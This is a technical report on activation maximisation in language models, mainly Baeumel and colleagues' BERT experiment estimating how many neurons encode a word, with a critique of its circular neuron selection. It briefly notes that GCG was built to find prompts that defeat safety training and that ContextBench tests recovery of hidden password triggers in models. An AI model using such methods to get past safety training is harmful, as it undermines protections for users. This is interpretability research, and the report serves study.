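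This suggests that many neurons together can identify a word even where single neurons cannot, but the searches being compared differ in more than the number of neurons. A search that reproduces a layer has to match low activations as well as high ones. Maximising an average rewards only high activations, so it uses less information than the same number of neurons could provide.

### Searching over real tokens

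A search can also avoid vectors between words by replacing one real token with another. If the input is a single token, the search can try the whole vocabulary. But 12 tokens from a vocabulary of BERT's size make about 10⁵⁴ combinations, so a search over longer inputs needs some way to choose which replacements to try.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, developed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) for this purpose. It builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues had introduced in 2023 to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training. EPO looks for a text t that maximises

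L(t) = f(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of t)

Here f(t) is the neuron's activation. The cross-entropy of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it after the preceding tokens, so predictable text has a low average cross-entropy. The number λ sets how much fluency counts, and with λ = 0 only activation matters.

In their experiments on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, the search ran as follows:

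1. It starts with eight random texts of 12 tokens each.
2. For each text, it computes the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors. This gives a rough estimate of how much every possible replacement would help at each position, and the search keeps the 512 most promising tokens per position.
3. It makes 32 variants of each text, replacing one token at a random position with one of the promising tokens.
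4. It runs the model on all 256 variants. For each of eight values of λ, it keeps the variant with the highest L.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one of the texts, to get away from local peaks.

The result is a range of texts, from fluent ones with moderate activation to strange ones with high activation.

One test case was an MLP neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and to the Spanish "ejemplo". The search with EPO showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example", which hardly ever occur in real text. Below an activation of about 5, many unrelated texts also activated the neuron. Looking only at the texts that activated it most would therefore have made it seem more selective than it is.

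Sixty runs on this neuron ended with maximum activations between 2.4 and 10.2, depending on the random start, so a single failed search over tokens is weak evidence that no better text exists. In Erhan and colleagues' small image networks, by contrast, most starts led to the same pattern.

Changing one token at a time works poorly when two tokens have to change together. Thompson and colleagues give the example of words that consist of two tokens, where replacing only one makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation at all. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in models that behave differently when their input contains a hidden password. EPO recovered a one-token password in about 5% of attempts and never recovered one of two or three tokens.

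ContextBench is a set of 715 tasks for comparing such methods. Most of the 205 tasks that involve activations target the latents of sparse autoencoders, so they would be hard to state in terms of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, and each of these directions is a latent. Another 500 tasks require changing a sentence in a short story so that the model expects a different word later on. In one story, economists judge a healthcare plan, and the goal was to make the model expect "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which made "rash" more likely, but in its medical sense instead of the intended one.

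Graham and colleagues also extended EPO in two ways. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist uses GPT-4o to write new variants of the current texts. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a few random ones, and uses a second language model to fill in the rest. Both can change several tokens at once. EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 60% of the latents, and EPO-Assist on 57%. All three methods beat the best examples from a text corpus on about 95% or more of the latents.

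These figures count only texts with an average cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range Graham and colleagues chose to match human writing. Thompson and colleagues put the upper end of normal text at about 6, although they measured it with a different model. Some of the winning texts in ContextBench may therefore fall within the range but be less natural than human writing.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) concentrates on the problem of local peaks. Its method starts with 5,000 single tokens and extends the most promising ones with tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then refines the texts with two kinds of replacement, one guided by the gradient and the other by the model's predictions. Three groups of texts develop separately so that one early success can't displace the others. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of 486 latents of the language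 model Gemma 2 2B, and a higher activation than EPO on 79%.

They also examined why the older methods get stuck. Tokens that the gradient ranked highly were hardly more likely to bring an improvement than lower-ranked ones, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. Replacing a token is a large change, and the gradient describes only the effect of tiny ones.

### Activation against readability

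A real token is a special case of a mixture of tokens, which is a special case of a free vector. The highest activation a free vector can reach is therefore at least as high as the best mixture's, which is at least as high as the best real token's. A search may miss the true maximum, but the gap between free vectors and real tokens can still be very large. In BERT, Baeumel and colleagues found free vectors that activated single neurons more than 30 times as strongly as the best vocabulary item. They criticised Gumbel-softmax because it excludes any optimum that lies between words.

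Real texts have a smaller version of the same trade-off. For one neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, EPO reached an activation of 2.6 with a fragment about "discoursing agencies". EPO's highest activation, 6.7, came from a run of word fragments that was nearly 2,000 times less probable per token under the model. Thompson and colleagues also tested random directions in the residual stream. EPO's results matched these directions better than anything in 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but among reasonably fluent results, ordinary text matched slightly better.

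The ranking of methods can even reverse depending on whether fluency counts. In ContextBench, EPO beat GCG on 92% of latents, because most of GCG's texts fell outside the permitted range. In Cardoso and colleagues' comparison of raw activation, GCG beat EPO on 63%. (They also let GCG optimise six texts independently, while EPO spent much of its effort on more fluent versions of similar texts.)

But fluent text is not always easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues had three people rate optimised texts on how clearly they showed the pattern behind a latent. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations and did not noticeably improve the ratings. Texts with higher activation tended to get better ratings, with a correlation of 0.65 for GCG. The raters could see an explanation of each latent and examples from real text, so this shows that they could recognise a known pattern in gibberish,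 which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

Cardoso and colleagues briefly tried optimising for two latents at once. A plain average would score activations of 10 and 0 the same as 5 and 5, so they used (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10, where a and b are the two activations. This scores the first pair 10 and the second 5,120, which strongly favours texts that activate both latents. For a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, the search found a text containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. Some pairs did not work because no text could activate both latents strongly at the same position.

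Free vectors are hard to read, but they make up for this when the goal is to recover a word. The search can end anywhere in the embedding space, so a result close to a word needs an explanation. A search over real tokens always ends in tokens, even if the neurons have nothing to do with words.

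## The BERT experiment: from single neurons to groups of 450

Baeumel and colleagues call their form of activation maximisation "feature textualization". It searches for a vector, not necessarily a word's embedding, that activates the chosen neurons as strongly as possible, then finds the word embeddings closest to it. They presented the work in December 2023 as the first large-scale attempt to adapt activation maximisation to large language models, and as a "cautionary tale" about interpreting single neurons. The closest words were mostly uninformative for single neurons, but for groups of a few hundred neurons the search often recovered the word the researchers had used to choose the group.

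### The search, step by step

Baeumel and colleagues kept the special markers on either side of the word fixed, as Bäuerle and Wexler had done, so the search changes only the middle position. It optimises 30,522 numbers there, one unrestricted weight for each vocabulary item, and works as follows:

1. It multiplies the 30,522 numbers by the embedding table. The result is a vector of 768 numbers, which enters BERT in place of a word's embedding.
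2. It runs BERT and reads the activation of the chosen neuron. For a group, it takes the average activation.
3. It computes how fast this activation would change with each of the 30,522 numbers, and adjusts them accordingly, with a learning rate of 100.
4. It repeats this until it has taken 5,000 steps.
5. It multiplies the final numbers by the embedding table once more and compares the resulting vector with every word embedding by cosine similarity.

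A small example shows what one step does. The vocabulary has three words, whose embeddings have only two numbers each: "sofa" is (1, 0), "couch" is (0.8, 0.6) and "unit" is (0, 1). The neuron's activation is 2x₁ − x₂, so its rate of change is 2 for the weight of "sofa", 1 for "couch" and −1 for "unit". Starting from zero, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives the words weights of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The weighted sum of the embeddings is then (0.28, −0.04), which is not the embedding of any word but points almost the same way as "sofa".

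A learning rate of 100 is less extreme than it seems next to 0.1, because BERT normalises its input vectors before the first layer. Once the optimised vector is long, making it longer hardly changes what the layers receive, and only its direction matters. The activation therefore can't grow without limit, even though the search doesn't restrict the vector's length. The gradient also shrinks as the vector grows, so a search with a low learning rate could slow down a lot.

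In this experiment, a neuron is one of BERT's 9,216 MLP output coordinates. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use the word only for hidden units of the MLP. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) also counts 9,216 neurons in BERT-base, but justifies this choice with evidence about coordinates of the residual stream. Two studies can therefore agree on the number of neurons in BERT and still measure different quantities.

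The choice of unit affects what "most active" means. Feldhus and Kopf count a hidden unit as active if its value is positive, which makes sense for values that have passed through GELU. An MLP output coordinate has no such threshold. A value of −2 shifts the residual stream as much as a value of 2, in the opposite direction, and could be just as important for representing a word. However, feature textualization only looks for inputs that increase the coordinates.

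### Single neurons respond to vectors unlike any word

Baeumel and colleagues first ran the search for 924 single neurons, about a tenth of the total. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5. The researchers also ran the vocabulary through BERT to find the word that activated each neuron most. These words produced an average activation of only 1.28, about 3% of what the optimised inputs produced. The share was slightly larger in the higher layers.

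The optimised inputs did not resemble words either. On average, an input's similarity to the nearest of the 30,522 word embeddings was only 0.124. That is lower than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit", which are not especially close. Even a random vector would have a similarity of about 0.15 to its nearest word if the embeddings all pointed in independent random directions. BERT's embeddings don't, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that the nearest word to an optimised input is close to arbitrary.

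This would also explain why two methods of labelling a neuron rarely gave the same word. One method picks the word nearest to the neuron's optimised input, and the other picks the word that activates the neuron most. If the neuron encoded a word, both methods should give that word. They gave different words for 99.7% of the 924 neurons, or all but about three.

Finally, they plotted the optimised inputs and the word embeddings together using principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. The optimised inputs occupied a different region from the words. (About 7,000 non-English symbols and unused entries, nearly a quarter of the vocabulary, formed two separate clouds.) A difference in either length or direction can separate two sets of vectors in such a plot, so the plot is weaker evidence than the low similarities.

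Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words are not faithful interpretations of single neurons. The low similarities support this better than the gap between 42.5 and 1.28 does. BERT never receives vectors like the optimised ones in normal use, so the activations they produce may play no role in how it processes text. A neuron could respond quite differently to different words within a range of about −1 to 1, even if an artificial vector can push it to 42.5.

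They also consider a less interesting explanation, that the optimised inputs are adversarial, as can happen in image networks. The embedding space has 768 dimensions and words occupy little of it, so the search may have found peaks in parts of the space that have nothing to do with language.

Attempts to describe single neurons without this kind of search have also had limited success. Feldhus and Kopf discuss a 2023 project in which Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL from texts that activated them strongly. A language model then predicted each neuron's activations from its description. The predictions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for only about 1,000 neurons. The difficulty is not specific to BERT's output coordinates or to single-word labels, since the project studied neurons in the strict sense and the descriptions could cover topics and phrases as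 well as words. But a low score can also result from a bad description or a bad prediction.

### Two ways to choose a word's neurons

For the group experiment, Baeumel and colleagues grouped neurons by their relevance to each of 100 target words. They drew 80 of the words at random from the vocabulary, leaving out items with non-Latin characters, and picked 20 by hand to make sure that frequent words were included. For each word, they used two methods to select the 10, 100, 250 or 450 most relevant neurons.

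Absolute selection takes the k neurons with the highest activation aᵢ(w). Relative selection judges the activation on the neuron's own scale, so that a neuron which is highly active for nearly every word does not automatically qualify. A simple score of this type is

rᵢ(w) = aᵢ(w) − āᵢ

where āᵢ is the neuron's average activation over the vocabulary. The two approaches can disagree, as in this invented example for the word "crowd":

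| Neuron | Activation for "crowd" | Average over all words | Highest for any word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If the group has only one neuron, absolute selection picks A. Relative selection picks B, because "crowd" raises B by 0.8 above its average and A by only 0.1. Dividing by the highest activation instead of subtracting the average would also pick B, since "crowd" brings B to 90% of its highest value and A to 67%. Neuron A would also be in the absolute groups of many other words, so its activity is weak evidence of which word is present.

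The groups presumably combine neurons from all 12 layers, since each target word has one group per size and selection method and the results aren't broken down by layer. In that case, 450 neurons are about 5% of the 9,216 candidates. If they all came from one layer, they would be 59% of its neurons, and the result would be much weaker evidence of how concentrated a word's encoding is.

The search then ran on each group with the same settings as before. The 100 words, four group sizes and two selection methods required 800 searches, or 4 million steps in total.

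### Results for groups

The table gives averages over the 100 target words. "Similarity" is the cosine similarity between the optimised input and the target word's embedding, and the last two columns give the group's average activation.

| Selection | k | Similarity to target | Target is the nearest word | Target is among the nearest 20 | Activation: optimised input | Activation: target word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
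| Absolute | 10 | 0.015 | 1% | 3% | 13.27 | 1.68 |
| Absolute | 100 | 0.140 | 22% | 32% | 3.32 | 1.07 |
| Absolute | 250 | 0.198 | 36% | 59% | 2.01 | 0.88 |
| Absolute | 450 | 0.263 | 53% | 66% | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| Relative | 10 | 0.008 | 0% | 2% | 8.94 | 1.07 |
| Relative | 100 | 0.085 | 48% | 63% | 2.40 | 0.87 |
| Relative | 250 | 0.207 | 67% | 75% | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| Relative | 450 | 0.266 | 65% | 68% | 1.16 | 0.69 |

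With ten neurons, the search almost always failed. The average similarity to the target was about the same as between two random vectors. Two or three targets ranked in the nearest 20, which is more than chance would produce, since a random ranking of the vocabulary would put a given word there less than once in a thousand times. The optimised input may therefore retain a trace of the word for a few small groups, but far too little to be useful.

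Larger groups did much better. With 250 neurons and relative selection, the target was the nearest of all 30,522 vocabulary items for 67 of the 100 words. A random guess would be right about once in 30,000 attempts, so the groups clearly contain information that leads the search towards the word. The similarities were still modest. The highest average, 0.266, corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees between the optimised input and the target word, so the search tends to end closer to the target than to other words, but still far from it.

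The selection method mattered about as much as the number of neurons. With relative selection, the target was found for 48 words using 100 neurons, nearly as many as the 53 found using 450 neurons with absolute selection. A researcher who used only absolute selection might therefore conclude that recovering a word takes several times as many neurons as it does with relative selection.

At 100 neurons, absolute selection gives a higher average similarity to the target than relative selection (0.140 against 0.085), but the target is the nearest word less than half as often. The direction that BERT's embeddings share may explain this. If absolute selection favours neurons that respond to most words, the search will tend to move along this direction, bringing it closer to the target but also to thousands of other words. Relative selection would favour neurons that separate the target from other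 words.

A similar effect could explain why going from 250 to 450 neurons under relative selection raises the similarity but not the number of words found. The additional neurons are less specific to the target, so they may move the input closer to words in general. One could check this by comparing the optimised input's similarity to the target with its average similarity to the whole vocabulary.

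The gap between optimised inputs and real words shrinks as the groups grow. The optimised input produced 33 times the activation of the best word for single neurons, but only 1.7 times the activation of the target word for groups of 450 under relative selection. Baeumel and colleagues take this as a sign that words may be suitable interpretations of some groups. But part of the decline would occur with any neurons, because the best input for a group is a compromise among its neurons. Baeumel and colleagues also point out that small groups of highly active neurons tend to contain neurons that can reach unusually high activations.

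Under absolute selection, each larger group contains the smaller ones, so the group averages in the last column also determine the average for the neurons each group adds. The ten most active neurons have an average activation of 1.68 for the target word. Those ranked 11 to 100 average about 1.00, those ranked 101 to 250 about 0.76, and those ranked 251 to 450 about 0.63. Activation therefore falls slowly, with no sign of a boundary between neurons that belong to a word and neurons that don't. Averages over 100 words could hide sharp boundaries for individual words, but they give no reason to expect any.

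### "Crowd" and the words that were not found

For the target word "crowd" and a group of 250 neurons, the nearest word to the optimised input was "crowd" itself, with a similarity of 0.38, followed by "crowds" and "audience" (both 0.23) and "audiences" (0.19). "Corresponding" also ranked first in its own search at 0.38, followed by "correspond" (0.27), "corresponds" (0.23) and "attached" (0.21). The result for "hilltop" was weaker. It ranked first at 0.28, ahead of "rooftop" (0.20), but the next two words were "horizon" and "buckingham" (both 0.18).

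Baeumel and colleagues picked these examples by hand and see the related words as a sign that the group encodes a word or concept. But related words would appear near the top even if the group contained information only about "crowd". Suppose "crowd" and "crowds" have a similarity of 0.6, a little less than "sofa" and "couch". A vector that has a similarity of 0.38 to "crowd" and is otherwise random would then have an expected similarity of 0.38 × 0.6 ≈ 0.23 to "crowds", which is the value they found. The list therefore does not show that the neurons represent a concept broader than the word "crowd".

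When the search missed the target, the results usually made no sense. In many cases, the nearest words were unrelated to one another and were mostly symbols. This happened even in the best condition, relative selection with 250 neurons, where 33 targets were not the nearest word, though eight of them were still among the nearest 20.

Baeumel and colleagues conjecture that when the method fails completely, the group did not encode the target word. The search may also have failed because it stopped at a local peak or found an adversarial input that activates the group strongly for reasons unrelated to the word. Repeating the search from several starting points would help distinguish these explanations, because if the group does not encode the word, the search should fail from nearly all of them.

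### What Baeumel and colleagues concluded

The firmest conclusion about groups in "How Many Neurons Encode a Word in a Language Model" is that ten or fewer neurons do not encode a word in BERT. The paper is more cautious about the upper end, where it says the results "could indicate" clusters of 250 to 450 neurons. It suggests that 450 may already be too many, because the share of targets found under relative selection fell from 67% to 65%, a difference of two words out of 100. Under absolute selection, however, the share was still rising, from 36% to 53%. The experiment also can't show whether larger groups would do better, because 250 and 450 were the two largest sizes tested.

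They acknowledge that their procedure may seem circular, because they use a word to choose the neurons and then check whether the neurons lead back to it. They think the experiment still tests whether feature textualization can produce word-like inputs when it should, and gives some idea of how many neurons together encode a word.

The experiment covers only one model and presents each word without context, but the neurons most active for "crowd" might change from one sentence to the next. Baeumel and colleagues say that future work should test longer inputs, larger models and models trained further for a particular task. But each new neuron or group requires its own search, so a complete study of a very large model would take too much computation. The researchers suggest looking for methods that interpret a model's weights in the embedding space without running the model.

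Another limitation is that the main experiments left out regularisation so that the optimised inputs would reflect only what the neurons respond to. In initial experiments with regularisers that pull the search towards the part of the space where words are, the optimised inputs became more similar to words. If regularisation also helps the search find the right word, smaller groups might be enough to identify it, and the estimate of 250 to 450 neurons would partly reflect the search method.

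Later research has mostly gone in other directions. Baeumel's *Selected publications* lists two papers from 2025 on how language models do arithmetic and one on neurons associated with particular languages, but no follow-up to feature textualization. Graham and colleagues prefer to target sparse autoencoder latents because they consider latents more precise units than neurons.

The most similar recent work is *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies GPT-type models. Its method also optimises a free vector and then looks for nearby tokens, but it tries to reproduce a complete hidden state, the full vector that the model computes at a position, instead of maximising an average over selected neurons. It then runs the nearest candidates through the model one by one and accepts the first that reproduces the hidden state closely enough. If none does, it uses the nearest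 token. Feature textualization has no such check. Adding one might help in cases like the eight targets that were among the nearest 20 tokens but not in first place.

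## Does recovering a word show how many neurons encode it?

The estimate of 250 to 450 neurons per word depends on an argument with three premises:

1. The input that most excites a group of neurons shows what the group encodes.
2. If that input is closer to one word than to any other, the group encodes that word.
3. The smallest group size at which this usually happens is the number of neurons the word needs.

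The estimate depends on all three premises, although Baeumel and colleagues do not set out the argument this way and they word their conclusion cautiously. Each premise is open to serious objections.

### What the most exciting input reveals

Baeumel and colleagues call their optimised inputs "maximally faithful" interpretations, because the search is free to find whatever input activates the neurons most. But such an input shows only where activity peaks, and two neurons that peak at the same input can respond very differently to others. For example, two neurons might both be silent at an input of 0 and fully active at 10, but one might stay almost silent until 9 while the other is almost fully active from 1 onwards.

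Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this point in *Don't trust your eyes*. Even if someone knows which inputs make a neuron most and least active, and how active it is on each, no method of predicting its activation on other inputs is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint. No method is even guaranteed to tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for convex functions.

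The proof concerns the worst case, which might not describe trained neurons, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary image classifier. They optimised images for its output neurons, such as the one for cats, and compared how the network processed them with how it processed photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, an optimised cat image produced activations about as different from those for cat photographs as photographs of other things did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The optimised image and the photographs therefore excited the same output neuron largely through different paths in the network.

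A similar check would be easy to do for BERT, because Baeumel and colleagues published their code and optimised inputs. One could run the optimised input for "crowd" through the model and compare the activations it produces in all 9,216 neurons with those for "crowd" and for unrelated words. If the optimised input resembled "crowd" only in the 250 neurons that the search had maximised, it would be a poor guide to how BERT processes the word.

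Baeumel and colleagues grant that their inputs may be adversarial. They did rule out greater vector length as the explanation for the high activations of single neurons. The optimised vectors were on average only 1.29 times as long as word embeddings (21.8 against 16.9), while the activations differed by a factor of more than 30. The direction of the vectors must account for most of the difference in activation, and the optimised directions were unlike those of any word.

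Looking up the word nearest to an input vector can miss a change that alters the model's prediction. Pena showed this in *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* (2025) with ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type. Pena started with a sentence about the animal that says "bark", where the model has to fill in the animal, and adjusted the sentence's embeddings until the model predicted a horse, with nearly the same predictions as for the animal that says "neigh". The vector for "bark" moved less than 0.8 in 500 steps, although the embeddings of "bark" and "neigh" are about 2.5 apart. Even after 10,000 steps, its nearest token was still "bark".

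Pena then replaced the original embeddings with random points from the region that the vocabulary occupies. The search again found vectors that produced nearly the same predictions, and they had hardly moved from their starting points. Their nearest tokens were still the arbitrary ones next to those points, except in Llama 3.2 1B, where the nearest tokens changed but still made no sense. Pena concludes that the inputs with a given effect form a vast set that passes close to almost every point in the space.

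Pena's search had an easier task than the one in the BERT experiment. It could adjust every word of a sentence and had to match only the prediction for one blank, so many solutions were to be expected. Feature textualization adjusts one vector, and larger groups of neurons constrain it more tightly. Still, Pena's experiment shows that a vector can have the right effect on a model without being near any relevant word. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models in general. It treats them as invertible if the input must consist of real tokens, but if arbitrary vectors are allowed, an input that reproduces the output need not resemble the original.

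### How the search favours shared directions

The optimised input also depends on how the search takes its steps. Baeumel and colleagues optimised a weight for each vocabulary item instead of the vector itself, so that the search would model the word and not its position or text segment. This choice has a side effect, which can be shown with a short derivation.

Let E be the embedding table, with one row per token, and let p be the list of 30,522 weights. The vector that stands in for the word's embedding is x = Eᵀp. If ∇a is the gradient of the activation with respect to x, the gradient with respect to p is E∇a. One step with learning rate η therefore changes p by ηE∇a, which changes x by

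Δx = Eᵀ(ηE∇a) = ηEᵀE∇a

If the search adjusted x directly, x would change by η∇a. The extra factor EᵀE makes the step larger along directions in which many embeddings have large components, relative to the other directions.

In the three-word vocabulary from the description of the search, searching through the weights makes the same neuron look more like a "sofa" neuron than searching directly does. With "sofa" at (1, 0), "couch" at (0.8, 0.6) and "unit" at (0, 1), the rows of EᵀE are (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.36). The gradient was (2, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, a direct step leads to (0.2, −0.1), which has a similarity of 0.89 to "sofa", while a step through the weights leads to (0.28, −0.04), which has a similarity of 0.99.

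The distortion could be large in BERT. Suppose all its embeddings have length 1 and the average similarity between two of them is 0.15, roughly as the figures for "sofa" suggest. The average squared component along the direction the embeddings share is then also about 0.15. The remaining 0.85 is spread over 767 other directions, about 0.0011 each. For the same slope, the search would move about 135 times as fast along the shared direction as along a typical other direction.

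The search moves away from words as quickly as towards them if that raises the activation. But in a 12-layer network with many peaks, the search's route can determine which peak it reaches, so part of an optimised input's similarity to words may come from the embedding table rather than the neurons. Repeating the search directly on x would show how much.

### When the nearest word is the wrong word

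A vector very close to a word's embedding can still act quite differently from the word. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues showed this in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) by adding sequences of free vectors to the input of GPT-2 Large. They trained the vectors to make the model do a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. A penalty also kept each vector close to the embedding of a chosen token, so that the nearest tokens spelled out an unrelated text.

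They tried this with five tasks and 62 texts, including random sentences and instructions for other tasks. The nearest tokens typically overlapped with the chosen text by 94% or more, while accuracy on the task fell by 2% or less. For instance, the nearest tokens could spell out instructions for writing a question, although the vectors made the model classify film reviews.

These vectors ended up near misleading words because Khashabi and colleagues pushed them there. In the BERT search, only the selected neurons and the shape of the embedding table can pull the input towards a word. The effect was also much weaker for short sequences. With four vectors, the researchers could not get the overlap above 60% without losing accuracy, and the BERT search optimises only one. Their result shows that the nearest word can be a bad guide, but not that it often is in BERT.

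The opposite error, in which a group has the information but the search misses the word, is easier to demonstrate. Baeumel and colleagues conjecture that when their method failed completely with 250 neurons, the group didn't encode the target word. But if every success means that the group encodes the word and every failure means that it doesn't, no result could count against the method. Testing the method requires cases where the group certainly has the information.

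In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different texts almost never produce exactly the same hidden state in GPT-type models. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. The full hidden states of a text therefore contain enough information to identify each of its tokens.

Gradient search still fails to find some tokens. In GPT-2 experiments in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, a quick version of the search took up to 600 steps per token, then tested the 100 tokens nearest to the optimised vector. It completely recovered only 35% of ten-token texts. With 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates, the share rose to 97.5%. The extra candidates mattered because, when the search got a token wrong, the correct one typically never became the nearest, however long the search ran. In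 a direct comparison, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that tests a real token after every step recovered all the texts.

The same information gave success rates from 35% to 100%, depending on the search. Errors were concentrated among frequent function words, whose embeddings lie in crowded parts of the space, while the search recovered words with more content almost perfectly. The 20 hand-picked target words in the BERT experiment include frequent ones, so it would be useful to check whether they failed more often than the other 80. If they did, crowding would explain the failures more naturally than a missing code.

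### Choosing neurons by the word they should recover

The selection of the groups is another problem, because Baeumel and colleagues chose the neurons for "crowd" by how strongly "crowd" activates them, and then tested whether these neurons lead back to "crowd".

Neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) that using the same data to select measurements and to analyse them can distort the results. A simulation published by MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, had four experimental conditions, A to D, and a brain region that responded equally to A and B. The researchers located the region by looking for places that responded more to A than to D. When they analysed the same data, the region seemed to respond more to A than to B, with p < 0.01. When they located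 the region with independent data, the false difference disappeared.

Single neurons can mislead in the same way. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons. If researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, the least active ones appear to become more active afterwards, because part of their low activity was due to chance and does not persist.

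Chance of this kind plays no role in the BERT experiment. BERT computes exactly the same activations each time it receives "crowd" on its own, so a second measurement would select the same neurons. The circularity arises because neurons that are very active for "crowd" are likely to become more active as the input moves towards "crowd", whatever their role in the model. Maximising their average therefore pulls the search towards the word.

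Relative selection ties the choice of neurons even more closely to the test. Baeumel and colleagues divide a neuron's activation for the target word by its highest activation for any vocabulary item. A neuron scores well if few other words activate it more than the target does. The test then checks whether any other word is closer to the optimised input than the target is. Both steps compare the target with the rest of the vocabulary, which may be one reason relative selection recovers more words.

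Baeumel and colleagues defend the design as a test of whether feature textualization produces words when it should. That test requires groups of neurons that are known to encode a word, and high activation does not establish that. We can use the 67% success rate to estimate how well the method works if we assume that the groups encode their words, or to estimate how many groups encode their words if we assume that the method works, but we cannot use it to do both.

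### Random neurons also lead back to the word

Applying the selection to neurons that have learned nothing shows how much it can achieve by itself. The following calculation is original to this report.

Suppose there are N neurons, and each has activation v · x, where x is the input and v is a list of d random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let w be the embedding of the target word, scaled to length 1. Each neuron's activation for w then follows a standard normal distribution. We select the k neurons with the highest activation for w and call their average activation λ.

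The average activation of the group is highest when the input points in the same direction as the sum of the k vectors. Each vector has a part along w and a part at a right angle to it. The parts along w add up to kλ. The other parts had no influence on the selection, so they point in random directions and mostly cancel out. The length of their sum is about √(k(d − 1)). The similarity between the optimised input and the target word is therefore

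cos = kλ / √(k²λ² + k(d − 1)) = λ√k / √(kλ² + d − 1)

The table below shows the calculated results for BERT, where d = 768 and N = 9,216. The last column repeats the similarities measured for absolute selection, which works the same way as the selection in the calculation.

| Group size k | λ | Similarity, random linear neurons | Similarity, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.34 | 0.36 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 0.69 | 0.140 |
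| 250 | 2.31 | 0.80 | 0.198 |
| 450 | 2.07 | 0.85 | 0.263 |

If the other words' embeddings point in independent random directions, the best of them reaches a similarity of only about 0.15. The search would therefore find the target at all four sizes. Even three neurons would usually be enough, since they give the target a similarity of 0.22. A near-synonym as close to the target as "couch" is to "sofa" would not change this, because with ten neurons it would reach about 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the target.

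None of these neurons has a learned connection to the word. We can recover the word from them because we chose the ones that happened to point towards it. Recovering a word is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned to encode it in those neurons.

The calculation also reproduces some of the patterns that look like signs of a code. The similarity rises with group size and peaks at 0.91 when the group contains about 27% of all neurons, or roughly 2,500. Beyond that, additional neurons add more noise than signal, and if the group contains every neuron, the optimised input is unrelated to the word. A best group size can therefore exist even if no cluster of neurons belongs to the word. The optimised input also activates a group of ten neurons 2.8 times as strongly as the target word does, but a group of 450 only 1.2 times as strongly. The similar decline in BERT is therefore not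 in itself a sign of a learned code.

A failed search also doesn't show that information is missing. With a single random neuron, the similarity to the target is about 0.14, so some other word will often be closer. But the neuron's activation is a different number for every word, so anyone who could read it precisely enough would know which word was present. The search discards this information because it looks only for the highest activation. The failure with ten neurons in BERT is therefore weak evidence that ten neurons contain too little information to identify a word.

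### Where the linear model falls short

BERT did much worse than random linear neurons at every group size, so the calculation is not a realistic model of the experiment. One reason is that BERT's neurons are not independent. If the parts of their vectors perpendicular to the target had an average correlation of only 0.05 with one another, they would cancel out less, and the similarity for 250 neurons would fall from 0.80 to about 0.34. The similarity would also peak at a much smaller group size, around 60 neurons.

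Correlation of this size cannot explain why the search fails with ten neurons, because the similarity would still be about 0.30. A more likely cause is that BERT's activations are not linear. When a group has only a few neurons, the search can find inputs that activate all of them but are far from any word. For ten-neuron groups under absolute selection, it reached about eight times the activation that the target word produces. Larger groups allow fewer such inputs, which may be the main reason the search recovers more words as groups grow.

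The model also assumes that the search adjusts the vector directly and that words have no shared direction. It cannot show that BERT's groups lead back to words for the same reason that random neurons do. Training could have given BERT groups that are specialised for words, but showing this would require a comparison with neurons that have no such specialisation, and the calculation suggests that zero is the wrong baseline.

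### From success rates to a number

Even if recovering a word showed that a group of neurons encodes it, the number of neurons would still be uncertain, partly because the experiment tested only four group sizes. With relative selection, the success rate rose from 0% at 10 neurons to 48% at 100, but the rate at 50 is unknown. So 100 neurons were enough for 48 of the 100 words, and some of these words may need far fewer.

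"Usually succeeds" also needs a definition. If it means that the search succeeds for more than half of the words, the smallest tested size that qualifies depends on how one selects neurons and what counts as success:

| Selection | Target is the nearest word | Target is among the nearest 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 450 | 250 |
| Relative | 250 | 100 |

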